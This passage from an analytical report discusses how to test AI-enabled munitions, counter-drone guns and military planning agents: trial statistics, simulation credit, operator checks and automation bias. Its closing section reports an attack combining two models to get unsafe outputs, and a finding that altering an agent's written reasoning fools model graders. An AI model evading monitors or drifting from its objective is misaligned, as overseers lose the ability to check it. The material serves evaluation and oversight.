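The correlation measures how similar the results for one vehicle are, from 0 (no more similar than results for different vehicles) to 1 (identical). At a correlation of 0.2, the 1,200 trials are equivalent to 1,200 / (1 + 29 × 0.2), or about 176, independent trials. If no errors occurred, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 1.7 per cent, nearly seven times the limit. A report that gave only the total of 1,200 error-free trials would make this look like a pass.

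Flying more passes over the same 40 vehicles barely helps, because at the same correlation even an unlimited number of looks would be worth no more than 200 independent ones. Testers would gain much more by adding vehicles. They could reach the equivalent of 1,197 independent looks with about 430 vehicles seen five times each, or about 270 seen 30 times each.

The correlation is uncertain. If it were 0.05, the 1,200 looks would count as about 490 independent looks, and if it were 0.5, only 77. A trial without errors has none from which to estimate the correlation, so testers have to use the errors of an earlier release or check how much the classifier's scores vary between passes over the same vehicle. They should choose the value before the trial and lean towards a high one. They should also account for similarities between vehicles, because 300 tractors of one model, filmed in one week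 in the same sunlight, are a narrower sample than 300 different vehicles filmed in varied conditions.

### Adding simulated runs to live ones

Few programmes can find over a thousand suitable vehicles, so their sponsors will want simulated runs to count as evidence too. One common method gives each simulated run a fraction of the weight of a live trial. At a weight of 0.1, ten simulated runs count as one live trial.

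The calculation starts with a *prior*, a statement of what testers believed about the error rate beforehand. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, and here it has about the same effect as one extra clean trial. After 300 clean live trials, there is a 95 per cent probability that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. If the programme adds 5,000 clean simulated runs, the bound depends on the weight:

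| Weight of each simulated run | Live trials that 5,000 runs replace | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.99% |
| 0.05 | 250 | 0.54% |
| 0.1 | 500 | 0.37% |
| 0.18 | 900 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.06% |

With the same test results, the munition fails at a weight of 0.1 and passes at about 0.18, so anyone who chooses the weight after seeing those results can decide whether it passes. The programme therefore has to set the weight before the live trials and justify it, mainly by how well the simulation predicted earlier flights that its engineers had not seen. If someone outside the programme would find 0.05 as defensible as 0.2, the evidence is not enough to determine whether the munition meets its limit.

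Even with an agreed weight, the sponsor could pass by running more simulations. At a weight of 0.1, it would need about 9,000 simulated cases instead of 5,000, and the extra runs would cost almost nothing. But they would share any flaws in the first 5,000. If the simulated tractors lack the hydraulic arm that confuses the classifier, no number of runs will reveal the problem. Testers should therefore also cap the total credit given to simulation. A sensible rule would let simulation count for no more than the live trials do, so the munition would need about 600 clean live trials to meet its limit. This would halve the live requirement, which is a large reduction given that the simulation may be wrong.

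Simulated errors need a separate rule. If the simulated munition attacks an ambulance, a weight of 0.1 would count the attack as a tenth of an error, which makes no sense when the system may have a fault. Testers should reproduce the scene outdoors to see whether the real system makes the same error.

### Hits and false engagements by the gun

The gun needs two scores because each requires a different trial. *Interception success* is the share of hostile drones that the gun stops, and measuring it requires shooting at drones. Measuring the false-engagement rate requires exposing the gun to friendly aircraft, birds and the base's own drones with the firing circuit disconnected. As with the munition's two rates, both results must come from the same release at the same threshold.

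Testers should also split interception success into selecting the target and destroying it. Suppose they fly 60 drones at the gun, which selects 57 and destroys 48, or 80 per cent of the total. The recognition model caused three of the 12 misses and aiming or ammunition caused the other nine, so a better model would prevent only a quarter of the misses.

Having too little evidence about interceptions is easier to tolerate than having too little about false engagements. If the gun stops 70 per cent of drones when its maker promised 90, the base is still better off than with no gun, provided that the commander knows the real figure and keeps people in shelters. But if the gun selects friendly aircraft as targets more often than anyone thought, the base may be worse off than with no gun. The rate of these false selections is also much harder to measure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that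 the gun would select fewer than one in 10,000 approaching friendly aircraft, the base would need about 30,000 approaches without a false selection, which is five years of its normal traffic.

### Why single drones say little about a raid

Suppose the gun stops 95 per cent of drones that arrive alone, and ten arrive together. The gun can aim at only one drone at a time. If it has 30 seconds before the raid arrives and needs six seconds for each drone, it can engage five, so at least five will get through even if it stops every drone it engages. Treating each result as independent and multiplying the single-drone rate would wrongly give a 60 per cent chance of stopping all ten.

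A source quoted in *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense*, an article in the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems, says that defences that engage drones one at a time can run out of interceptors or fail to re-aim before the drones arrive. Neither failure can appear in a trial with one target. A raid may also cause recognition errors that a single drone would not, for example when two drones cross paths and the tracker swaps them.

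Testers should therefore increase the size of the raid step by step until the defence fails, and record how it fails. They should count each raid, rather than each drone, as one trial, because a jammed gun or a tracking error affects every drone that follows. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the gun stops an entire four-drone raid at least 90 per cent of the time, they would need 29 successful raids in a row, using 116 target drones. If each raid costs too much, they can film real multi-drone flights with the gun inert to measure tracking and re-aiming, and save live fire for a few raids near the size at which the defence fails.

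Larger raids may require simulation. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* says that safety, security, cost and logistics limit live testing. It lists approved stand-ins for swarms of uncrewed aircraft and boats among the targets the Navy still needs for testing lasers that defend ships. It also calls for expanding a simulator, the Joint Simulation Environment, for fights too dense or complex to stage on the main ranges. Such a simulator could show how the gun divides its time among 50 drones, but only if it uses aiming times and errors measured in live raids.

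### Covering many conditions with few shots

Testers might want to know how darkness, low flight, drone size, speed and background clutter affect the gun. With two settings for each, these five conditions make 32 combinations. If testers start from an easy case and change one condition at a time, most shots give information about only one condition.

In a *fractional factorial design*, every shot helps to measure the effect of every condition. Testers can choose 16 combinations so that eight shots take place at night and eight by day, while the same 16 shots also divide evenly between low and high flight, small and large drones, and so on. The earlier method of covering each pair of settings is good at finding faults, but this balance also lets testers estimate how much each condition matters.

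A smaller design of only eight shots might not separate the effect of speed from the joint effect of darkness and low flight. The 16-shot design avoids that problem but still cannot measure small differences in the hit rate. If three of the 16 shots miss, all at night, darkness may not be the cause, because luck alone would put all three misses at night or all three in daytime about one time in five. Testers should therefore record measurements such as how far each burst passed from the drone, as well as hits. A doubling of the average miss distance at night may be clear even when every drone is destroyed.

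DOT&E supports this kind of experimental design as a way to get the most information from scarce resources. To judge whether a set of trials is adequate, the U.S. Department of Defense manual on operational testing also suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, and whether combinations of conditions found in the field appear in the tests. These are good checks on variety, but they don't establish how many trials are needed. Even sixteen perfectly varied shots would support only the claim that the error rate is below about 17 per cent.

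### When to stop

If a plan allows one error in 1,896 trials, the testers can stop at the second error, because the munition can no longer pass. Stopping early for success is more dangerous. Suppose a programme plans 1,197 trials with no errors allowed, but an error occurs. It extends the test to about 1,900 trials and allows one error, then to about 2,520 with two, and finally to about 3,100 with three. Each of these would be a fair test if the programme had chosen it at the start. But with four chances to pass, a munition with an error rate right at the limit would pass about 11 per cent of the time instead of 5.

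The statistician Abraham Wald developed a better method in the 1940s, partly for inspecting munitions. His *sequential test* sets rules, before the first trial, for when to pass a munition, fail it or continue testing. One such plan would give a munition with an error rate of 0.1 per cent an 80 per cent chance of passing, and one with an error rate of 0.25 per cent only a 5 per cent chance. The munition would pass after about 1,845 trials without an error, and each error would add about 610 to the number required. It would fail if errors came too quickly, for example two in the first 180 trials. On average, the better munition would need about 3,260 trials and the worse one about 1,700, compared with about 4,740 for the fixed plan with similar protection.

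Some errors, such as the gun selecting a crewed aircraft as a target, should stop a trial even if they happen only once. Once engineers change the model to correct the fault, clean trials of the old version no longer count fully as evidence for the new one.

### A defensive system with two live flights

Public test reports rarely describe weapons as AI-enabled, but they show how many live trials armed forces conduct. The US Army's Indirect Fire Protection Capability launches missiles to defend fixed sites against air attack. Soldiers tested a prototype at White Sands, New Mexico, from July to November 2024. DOT&E's *Indirect Fire Protection Capability Increment 2 (IFPC Inc 2)* bases its assessment of how well the prototype worked on two live missile flights.

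The Army had planned to supplement the flights with many simulated engagements. But nobody had approved the missile simulation for this use before the test, and it failed to simulate a flight for most of the engagements the crews ordered. DOT&E did not analyse the simulation results. The Army also cancelled a flight against several targets, so the live flights provided no evidence about saturation. The crews completed only 22 of 52 planned reloading drills because the vehicles that lift the magazines leaked hydraulic fluid. A developmental test of the missile alone would have missed that fault, which could leave a base defenceless after the first salvo.

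DOT&E found that soldiers using the system could defeat some of the intended threats, and called for more live tests against several threats at once, under jamming and cyberattack. The Army nevertheless sent prototypes to South Korea in the 2025 fiscal year. That decision may be justified where the alternative is a gap in the defences, because the main risk in the published findings is that the system will fail to stop an attack. Sending prototypes would be harder to justify for a system that might target friendly aircraft.

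The Army's IBCS, the command software to which IFPC connects, had a better result. In the final flight of a later operational test, soldiers used it against two manoeuvring cruise missiles and destroyed both with the first interceptor fired at each, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army successfully tests Northrop Grumman's IBCS system against cruise missiles*. The flight shows that the complete chain can work, but it is weak evidence of how often it will, because a system that destroys each target only 23 per cent of the time would still destroy both in about one of every 19 such flights.

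Common standards could make small trials more useful by letting testers combine or compare their results. MeriTalk reported that an exercise in Lithuania assessed more than 20 counter-drone systems and was the first to use evaluation standards from a joint American task force. A base choosing a gun could learn a good deal from such an exercise if every supplier's system faced the same drones.

### Offensive missiles with few shots

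The US Navy's AARGM-ER is a long-range missile that homes in on enemy radars. In fiscal year 2025, the Navy fired three from an F/A-18F at a realistic air-defence target in California, and one test succeeded. Range safety staff ended one of the other two flights after release. One success in three is consistent with a true success rate from about 1 to 91 per cent. DOT&E's *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile* describes the data as insufficient for even a preliminary assessment.

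The Navy was right to stop firing until engineers could correct the problems. DOT&E advised more captive-carry flights before firing resumed, to find faults without using up missiles. The missile can also fly farther than most test ranges can accommodate, so the Navy has had to fire from one range at targets in another. The schedule is more troubling, because the missile would be declared ready for initial use in late 2026, before formal operational tests were due to begin.

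The Army had more test shots for its Precision Strike Missile, which can hit ground targets at least 400 kilometres away. It fired the last eight production qualification shots by April 2025 and completed its main operational test that September. The performance results are classified. Even if all eight qualification shots had succeeded, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the success rate was at least 69 per cent. In *Precision Strike Missile (PrSM)*, DOT&E approved the test plan but asked the Army to fund more missiles, to improve the chance of testing an adequate number. It also wanted shots under GPS jamming and enough reliability tests to reach statistical confidence.

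The Navy's LRASM anti-ship missile shows how long an evidence gap can last. The Navy decided to field version 1.1 in the 2023 fiscal year after a quick assessment, and production delays pushed the formal operational tests into the next year, according to DOT&E's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*. A live firing in July 2024 did not produce the data needed to assess the missile's lethality. The following year the Navy was still preparing its simulation, meant to make up for scarce live firings, for approval. DOT&E warned that validating the lethality models would be difficult without data from a live missile.

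Such gaps are common. In the 2025 fiscal year, DOT&E judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The proportions were similar over the previous nine years. The reasons for the shortfalls included fielding before operational testing, poor simulations, and test versions that differed from the fielded ones. The office also disapproved one test plan and one master plan, in both cases because the programme lacked the resources to validate its simulations.

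These reports mainly concern whether weapons hit what their crews intended. The public accounts of IFPC, AARGM-ER and the Precision Strike Missile contain no false-engagement rates. Classified reports may have them, but test programmes that struggle to fire three missiles are not set up to test a munition against 1,200 different tractors, lorries and buses. A sponsor who tests the same way will have plenty of evidence about whether a weapon hits tanks, but very little about whether it wrongly attacks anything else.

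### When there are not enough trials

A sponsor who can afford only 300 independent live trials can still support an error limit of 1 per cent if none of the trials produces an error. With a detection rate of 90 per cent, at least 18 of every 100 objects would then have to be tanks for 95 per cent of the munition's strikes to be against true targets, compared with five at the original limit. The trials would therefore support a narrower claim, that the munition is useful against an armoured column in the open but not for searching a thinly held front.

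The sponsor can also narrow the claim by excluding some kinds of non-target. If farm machines, ambulances, buses and lorries must each meet the 0.25 per cent limit, the programme needs nearly 4,800 clean trials. Confining the munition to a desert without farms or bus routes would halve that number. But commanders would need a reliable way to know that the excluded vehicles are absent, and testers should check that they have one. Raising the error limit without restricting the use would be cheating, because the same people would face the same weapon with less evidence that it is safe for them.

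If the narrower use is not worth having, the programme can *keep requiring the operator's approval*. A classifier that wrongly proposes one in 100 non-targets as targets may still help a crew who have time to look at each picture. The programme still needs trials to measure how often the operator catches the mistakes.

The remaining choice is not to field the weapon. This is right when the sponsor wants the munition to attack without its link, cannot obtain the trials, and cannot confine it to places where the available evidence is enough. Supporters will argue that troops may die without it, and in a desperate defence that argument has force. It can justify paying for more test vehicles, borrowing an ally's range or accepting a worse detection rate, but it cannot justify treating 300 trials as if they provided as much evidence as 1,200.

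## Testing the operator together with the machine

An operator who approves every strike is one of the weapon's safeguards, so testers have to measure how many mistakes the classifier makes and how many of them operators catch.

### What an operator's check is worth

Suppose the munition's classifier wrongly selects 2 per cent of non-targets, which is eight times its limit. The sponsor agrees to use the munition only while the data link works, so that an operator can approve or reject each vehicle it proposes. With five true targets among 100 objects, as before, the munition proposes an average of 4.5 targets and 1.9 non-targets, so about 70 per cent of its proposals are right.

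If operators reject 90 per cent of the wrong proposals, the combined false-engagement rate of classifier and operator falls to 0.2 per cent, just inside the limit. The positive predictive value rises to 4.5 / (4.5 + 0.19), or about 96 per cent. If the same operators reject only 30 per cent of the wrong proposals under pressure, the false-engagement rate is 1.4 per cent and the predictive value about 77 per cent.

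Both results assume that operators never reject a correct proposal. The table shows what happens if they sometimes do:

| Wrong proposals rejected | Correct proposals rejected | False-engagement rate | Detection rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2% | 90% | 70% |
| 90% | None | 0.2% | 90% | 96% |
| 30% | None | 1.4% | 90% | 77% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.2% | 72% | 95% |
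| 30% | 20% | 1.4% | 72% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 1% | 45% | 70% |

When operators reject a fifth of the real tanks, the predictive value hardly changes, but the munition no longer achieves its claimed detection rate of 90 per cent. The operators in the last row stop half the wrong strikes, but they also stop half the right ones, so a strike that goes ahead is no more likely to be right than if nobody had checked. If a programme reported only how many wrong strikes its operators stopped, this check could look like a useful safeguard.

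The rejection rate also depends on which mistakes the classifier makes. The operator usually sees the same picture as the classifier, so a burnt-out tank under netting may well fool both. For example, operators might catch 98 per cent of wrongly proposed lorries but only half of wrongly proposed burnt-out tanks. If burnt-out tanks make up a sixth of the classifier's errors and lorries the rest, operators catch 90 per cent overall. On an old battlefield where burnt-out tanks make up five-sixths of the errors, the same operators catch 58 per cent, even though they recognise each type as well as before.

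### Experiments on trusting the machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other information should lead a person to reject it. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's output despite good evidence that it is reliable. The same operator can show both, on different days or with different kinds of picture.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real ones. In most of the real rounds, after giving a first answer, they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.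 The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with a recommendation. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But their main measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it shows reliance on advice rather than bias. The average participant also got only 2.65 of the five practice identifications right, barely better than guessing, so taking advice was often sensible. The study gives a good reason to test operators with different amounts of experience, but it is weak evidence of how many wrong proposals they would approve.

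*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a newer experiment that addresses that question more directly. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. The study compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, cadets switched to the algorithm's answer in an estimated 8 per cent of the cases in which it was wrong, compared with an estimated 18 per cent for the other group.

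Those figures overstate how well both groups would check a machine, because they count only people who changed their minds. Someone who independently makes the same mistake as the algorithm and sticks to it has also failed to catch it. Cadets got 77 per cent of their practice identifications right. If their first answers were equally good in the easier rounds, they would have started out wrong in about 23 per cent of the cases in which the algorithm was also wrong. Adding the 8 per cent who switched, they would have missed about 31 per cent of the algorithm's errors and caught roughly 69 per cent. By the same calculation, the public, who got 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, would have caught about 34 per cent. Identifying aircraft shapes on a screen is different from identifying tractors in a desert, but operators who caught errors as well as the cadets would reduce the munition's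 false-engagement rate only to about 0.6 per cent, more than twice the limit.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups refused correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is probably too high and so overstates algorithm aversion. It covers 516 cadet trials, close to the number of easier rounds in which cadets should have received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). Advice that was right or wrong at random should have contradicted a cadet's first answer in only about half of those rounds. Many of the "refusals" may therefore be cases in which cadets were already right and kept their answer.

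The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having undergone "extensive testing and training" as when it was described as still being tested. The advisers described as well tested were wrong at random like the others, so the cadets were trusting a label. Kahn and colleagues treat the difference as a sign of well-judged trust, which it would be if the description were true. A munition's crew will also hear that their weapon has passed its trials, and some will check its proposals less carefully as a result.

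The experiment does not show that West Point's training caused the difference between the groups, because the cadets were volunteers who had more technical education than the public and took the test three years later. The task also differs from an operator's because participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice. The munition's operator sees a picture with a box already drawn around a "tank" and may never form an independent view.

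### A crew that misread good data

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used, and was climbing towards Dubai. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. Iran's government maintained that the attack was deliberate.

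The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's accounts with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a code used by civil aircraft, but several crew members had reported that it was descending and speeding up. An operator had also picked up a military code, which probably came from a different aircraft at Bandar Abbas. The investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led some of the crew to unconsciously distort the data to fit what they expected.

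According to the Navy's findings, Aegis recorded the airliner's height and code correctly, but the crew made the identification, and they misread the evidence rather than deciding to distrust it. The display made the misreading easier because the ship's large screens did not show altitude. Someone had to read it as a number on a smaller screen and compare several readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The findings therefore don't support the broader claim by Kahn and colleagues, who cite the case as algorithm aversion and write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output.

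The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 believed a wrong label, while the Vincennes crew failed to notice correct data that contradicted what they expected. A test that only plants wrong labels would catch only the first kind of failure. Testers should also give crews correct data that contradict their expectations and check whether they notice.

### A trial for crews

The people in the trial should come from the units that will use the weapon, because engineers who built the display already know where to look and what the classifier tends to get wrong. The crews should work at a wartime pace and for wartime hours, with radio traffic, other duties and as many video feeds as they would have to watch in war. If a commander plans to have one operator approve proposals from six munitions, results from an operator with one munition are of little use.

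Testers then plant cases whose right answers they know:

| Planted case | What the crew should do | What testers measure |
|---|---|---|
| The munition proposes a tractor | Reject it | Share of wrong proposals rejected, and the time taken |
| It proposes a real tank, but an old radio report says the area is empty | Check again, then approve | Share of correct proposals rejected |
| It ignores a tank in plain view | Notice the tank and report it | Share of missed targets that the crew finds |
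| People climb out of the tank after the crew has approved the strike | Press stop | Share of attacks that end in time |
| The picture freezes while the rest of the display keeps updating | Withhold approval | Share of crews who notice |

The third case is there because people may also fail to act when a machine gives no alert. The West Point experiment could not measure this because participants could change their answers only after receiving advice.

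The wrong proposals should be mistakes that the classifier made in earlier trials, because invented ones may be too obvious, like a bus in the middle of an empty plain. The operator also needs a working stop control. During inert trials, pressing it should make the drone that carries the munition's camera break off its dive, and testers should measure the time from the press to the turn. With a dummy button, they would record that the operator reacted in two seconds but miss a three-second delay in the link.

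Planted errors should turn up about as often as real ones, because people miss a larger share of things when they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7 per cent of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. With a 2 per cent classifier, nearly a third of the proposals in the running example are wrong, which would keep most operators suspicious. With one that just meets the 0.25 per cent limit, only one proposal in 20 is wrong, so operators would probably miss a larger share of the errors.

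More accurate software can make crews less likely to catch its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If engineers halve the classifier's error rate from 2 to 1 per cent, but operators relax and reject 70 per cent of wrong proposals instead of 90, the rate of errors that get past both rises from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. Crews may also have learned the old release's typical errors. An operator who knows that Release 4.2 confuses lorries with tanks will check lorries closely, but may approve strikes on tractors that Release 4.3 misidentifies. A retrained model needs a new trial with crews, even if it performs better on every set of recorded images.

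If testers plant errors at a realistic rate of one in 20, they need 600 proposals to include 30 errors. If crews reject 27 of the 30, the observed rate is 90 per cent, but testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is at least about 76 per cent. Combined with the classifier's 2 per cent error rate, that would leave a false-engagement rate of up to 0.48 per cent, nearly twice the limit. The evidence is weaker if only three crews saw the 30 errors, because one careless crew would fail many times. Testers should use as many crews as they can find and give each only a few planted errors.

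Crews who don't understand what is going on can also make correct decisions. Testers commonly check a crew's understanding by blanking the screen without warning and asking questions, such as whether the track is climbing or descending, which munition has lost its link, and what that munition will do next. A question about altitude during an exercise might have exposed the problem on the Vincennes. The engineer Mica Endsley developed this method for pilots. It interrupts the task, so testers should keep these runs separate from those that measure reaction times.

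The same crews can compare displays. One version might show the classifier's score beside each picture, another might leave it out, and a third might ask the operator to name the vehicle before it shows the classifier's answer. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the designs most effective against automation bias make people verify the output independently. The third version does this, but it takes longer, and a hurried operator may learn to type "tank" every time. Only a trial under full workload would show whether it helps.

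### When the gun has seconds to fire

In its automatic mode, the gun fires unless the operator intervenes. Suppose it marks a track as selected three seconds before firing, and operators take an average of four seconds to notice a mistake, decide and press stop. If their times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one second, they will stop about 16 per cent of wrong engagements. With four seconds of warning they would stop half, and with six seconds about 98 per cent. An average reaction time equal to the warning time is therefore far from good enough, and testers should report the share of wrong engagements that operators stopped before the first round was fired.

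A raid makes supervision harder. If the gun selects ten tracks in 20 seconds, an operator who needs four seconds for each can examine only five. The other five are unsupervised, even though the operator is at the console and the button works.

To justify a supervised automatic mode, the base has to show that operators are too slow to approve every engagement but quick enough to stop the wrong ones. Both can be true, because an operator who ignores nine obvious drones may have time to study the one odd track. But the base should demonstrate both with the same crews in the same raids. If the crews can't pick out the odd track, the mode is autonomous in practice, and its evidence should meet the standard for a weapon that nobody can stop.

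The base can give operators more useful work before a raid, such as closing the sectors that friendly aircraft are using. The gun could also wait for the operator's approval before firing on any track near the approach path, and fire on its own only at other tracks. Testers would then check whether crews close the right sectors and remember to update them when controllers divert a flight.

### The dispute over Gaza

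The most contested example of human review involves target lists rather than a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes two tools that Israel's military has used in Gaza. The Gospel lists buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender rates people by their suspected links to armed groups.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that officers had little real involvement in approving Lavender's suggestions. In the extract that Longreads (2024) published, one of his sources said that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" and usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. UPI (2024) reported that an officer who had used the tool gave The Guardian the same figure and said he reviewed dozens of targets a day. The sources also said that Lavender had listed as many as 37,000 people at one point, and that the military knew it was only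 90 per cent accurate. Fortune (2024) noted that the sources were unnamed and that it could not verify their accounts.

The Israeli military (IDF) disputes this. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes its statement to The Guardian that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. A spokesman said that analysts must examine each target independently, and that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve it. In its own account, the IDF adds that its procedures forbid striking whole categories of target without assessing each strike individually. It later told The Washington Post, in an article carried by the NZ Herald, that the tools had if anything made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

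Outside experts disagree too. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and tiredness together probably caused the hurried reviews. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were likely incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty commanders required.

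The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a rule that two people must approve every target can be followed even if both approve it in 20 seconds. Settling the matter would require records of how long reviewers took, what they looked at, and how many suggestions they rejected. Without them, the existence of a rule is weak evidence that the check worked, and anonymous accounts can't show how common the hurried reviews were.

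If the reports are accurate, giving reviewers more time would not have been enough to solve the problem. Confirming that a person is a man can catch an error only when the tool has marked a woman. If nine in ten of the people wrongly marked were men, that check could catch at most one error in ten, however carefully the reviewer did it. And if commanders had decided to accept weak evidence, an attentive reviewer who followed the rules would still have approved the strike. A trial therefore has to test the review procedure, including the information it gives reviewers, as well as their alertness.

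### How far to rely on approval

Many people regard human approval as the main safeguard on these weapons, and there is a good case for it. The munition's operator may know that a friendly unit has moved into the search area, or notice that a tank's crew is surrendering, and the classifier cannot use either fact. A person can also be suspicious of something that nobody thought to put in the training data.

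But approval takes time, and in defence the delay can be deadly. The gun in the earlier raid had 30 seconds and needed six for each drone, so it could engage five of the ten. If an operator takes four seconds to approve each target and the gun waits, it can engage only three. If the operator can approve the next target while the gun is still firing at the last, it can engage four. Better console software would restore one of the two lost engagements, but the other drone might hit the barracks. The delay matters less for the munition, which can usually circle, unless the target is moving or the link is about to fail.

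False assurance is harder to see. Once a programme has promised that a person will check every target, officials may accept a poor classifier and spend the budget for improving it elsewhere. The promise also makes it easy to blame the operator for a bad strike, which is unfair to someone who was tired and had four seconds to check a target labelled "95%".

A programme can avoid most of this by assuming that operators catch no more errors than the trials support. Its calculations should use the lower confidence bound on the rate at which operators reject wrong proposals, measured in the busiest conditions in which commanders may use the weapon. If crews reject 90 per cent of wrong proposals from two munitions but 30 per cent from six, the approval should limit each operator to two, and a commander who needs more munitions in the air will need more operators.

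## General-purpose AI models in weapons decisions

The munition's classifier takes a picture and returns a score, so testers can count its mistakes. A *general-purpose model*, like those behind chatbots, accepts almost any request and may return anything from one word to a battle plan. An *agent* is software that gives such a model tools, memory and a goal, and lets it work through many steps without further instructions. The Pentagon's manual on operational testing does not yet cover general-purpose models, but armed forces are already buying agents to advise the people who choose targets.

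In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing in its announcement. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that current test methods can support some narrow claims about such systems but no broad ones.

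Suppose the munition's commander has a planning agent that reads reconnaissance reports, requests new drone images, estimates how many tanks are in each area and recommends where to send the munition, but never fires anything. The munition's 0.25 per cent limit is based on at least five objects in 100 being true targets. If the agent reports five in 100 for an area where the true figure is one in 100, the predictive value drops from 95 to 78 per cent, even though the classifier is working as it did in trials. The commander has to approve the area, but probably relies on information the agent compiled.

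### Where the link between test and use weakens

Richard and colleagues find difficulties at three levels. The *model* is opaque even to its developer, so testers can only observe how it responds to the inputs they try. The *agent* adds memory and tools, and feeds each step's output into the next. The *deployed system* adds other agents and the staff who work with them, and some failures appear only when all of these work together.

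The study extracted 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and identified eight assumptions behind them. All eight hold less well for agents. The last column applies these assumptions to the planning agent.

| What ordinary tests assume | How an agent weakens it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Similar requests can lead to very different actions | Two small boundary changes look alike, but one takes in a village |
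| Testers know what inputs the system will receive | It chooses its own sources | It finds an old report that no tester supplied |
| The connected systems stay the same | Tools and other agents can join after approval | An ally's drone feed is added |
| Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process | An early variation affects every later step | The same reports lead to different search areas |
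| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes without a new release | It treats last week's guess as a fact |
| The objective stays the same | It reorders its priorities | It starts to favour speed over certainty |
| Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | Agents exchange free text that nobody specified | "Possible tanks" becomes "tanks" |
| An operator can understand and stop it | It works fast and is hard to follow | It proposes areas faster than staff can check them |

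These weaknesses affect the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. A programme could run every required test honestly and record the results correctly, yet still have no good reason to expect the model to behave the same way in the field. In an assurance case, this would be a gap in the argument column, which reviewers may read less carefully than the evidence.

Agents are cheap to run, so testers may be especially tempted to repeat the same scenarios, which produces weak evidence. Running ten scenarios 100 times each gives 1,000 results but covers only ten situations. The correction for repeated looks at one tractor applies here too. If runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 runs provide about as much evidence as 48 independent ones.

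Testing each part separately can also mislead, because good results for two components don't guarantee a good result for the combination. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker who combined two models got unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time, although each model complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. The attacker chose the combination deliberately, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a headquarters would cause such a failure by accident.

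Human staffs could also fail many of these tests, which is a reasonable objection to demanding perfection from an agent. Officers choose their own sources, remember rumours as facts and write different plans from the same reports, yet a major does not have to complete 1,200 trials before advising a general. However, because officers differ, one may catch another's mistake, whereas every headquarters that uses the same model may make the same mistake at the same time. An agent may also produce far more recommendations than a major could.

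The paper acknowledges that it inferred the weaknesses from how agents work and from public documents, without testing an agent in a command post, and that classified programmes may have better methods. It also identifies the operator's ability to supervise as a problem but doesn't assess solutions.

### Claims that testers could still support

The main recommendation is to replace "the agent is safe for planning" with narrower claims. A programme might claim only that the planning agent ranks search areas within one desert, using four named sources, for staff who can see the original reports. Self-driving car developers similarly list the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. Richard and colleagues note that the comparison is imperfect because a battlefield is harder to describe in advance and includes an enemy who wants the agent to fail.

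Testers should grade the steps an agent takes as well as its answer. An agent might recommend the right area after misreading the date on a report, and a test that checked only the recommendation would pass it. Reading through the steps of thousands of runs is slow, so developers often use another model as the grader, and that model needs testing too. According to one study in the review, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions alone could raise such graders' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues therefore consider model graders better suited to exploration than to certification.

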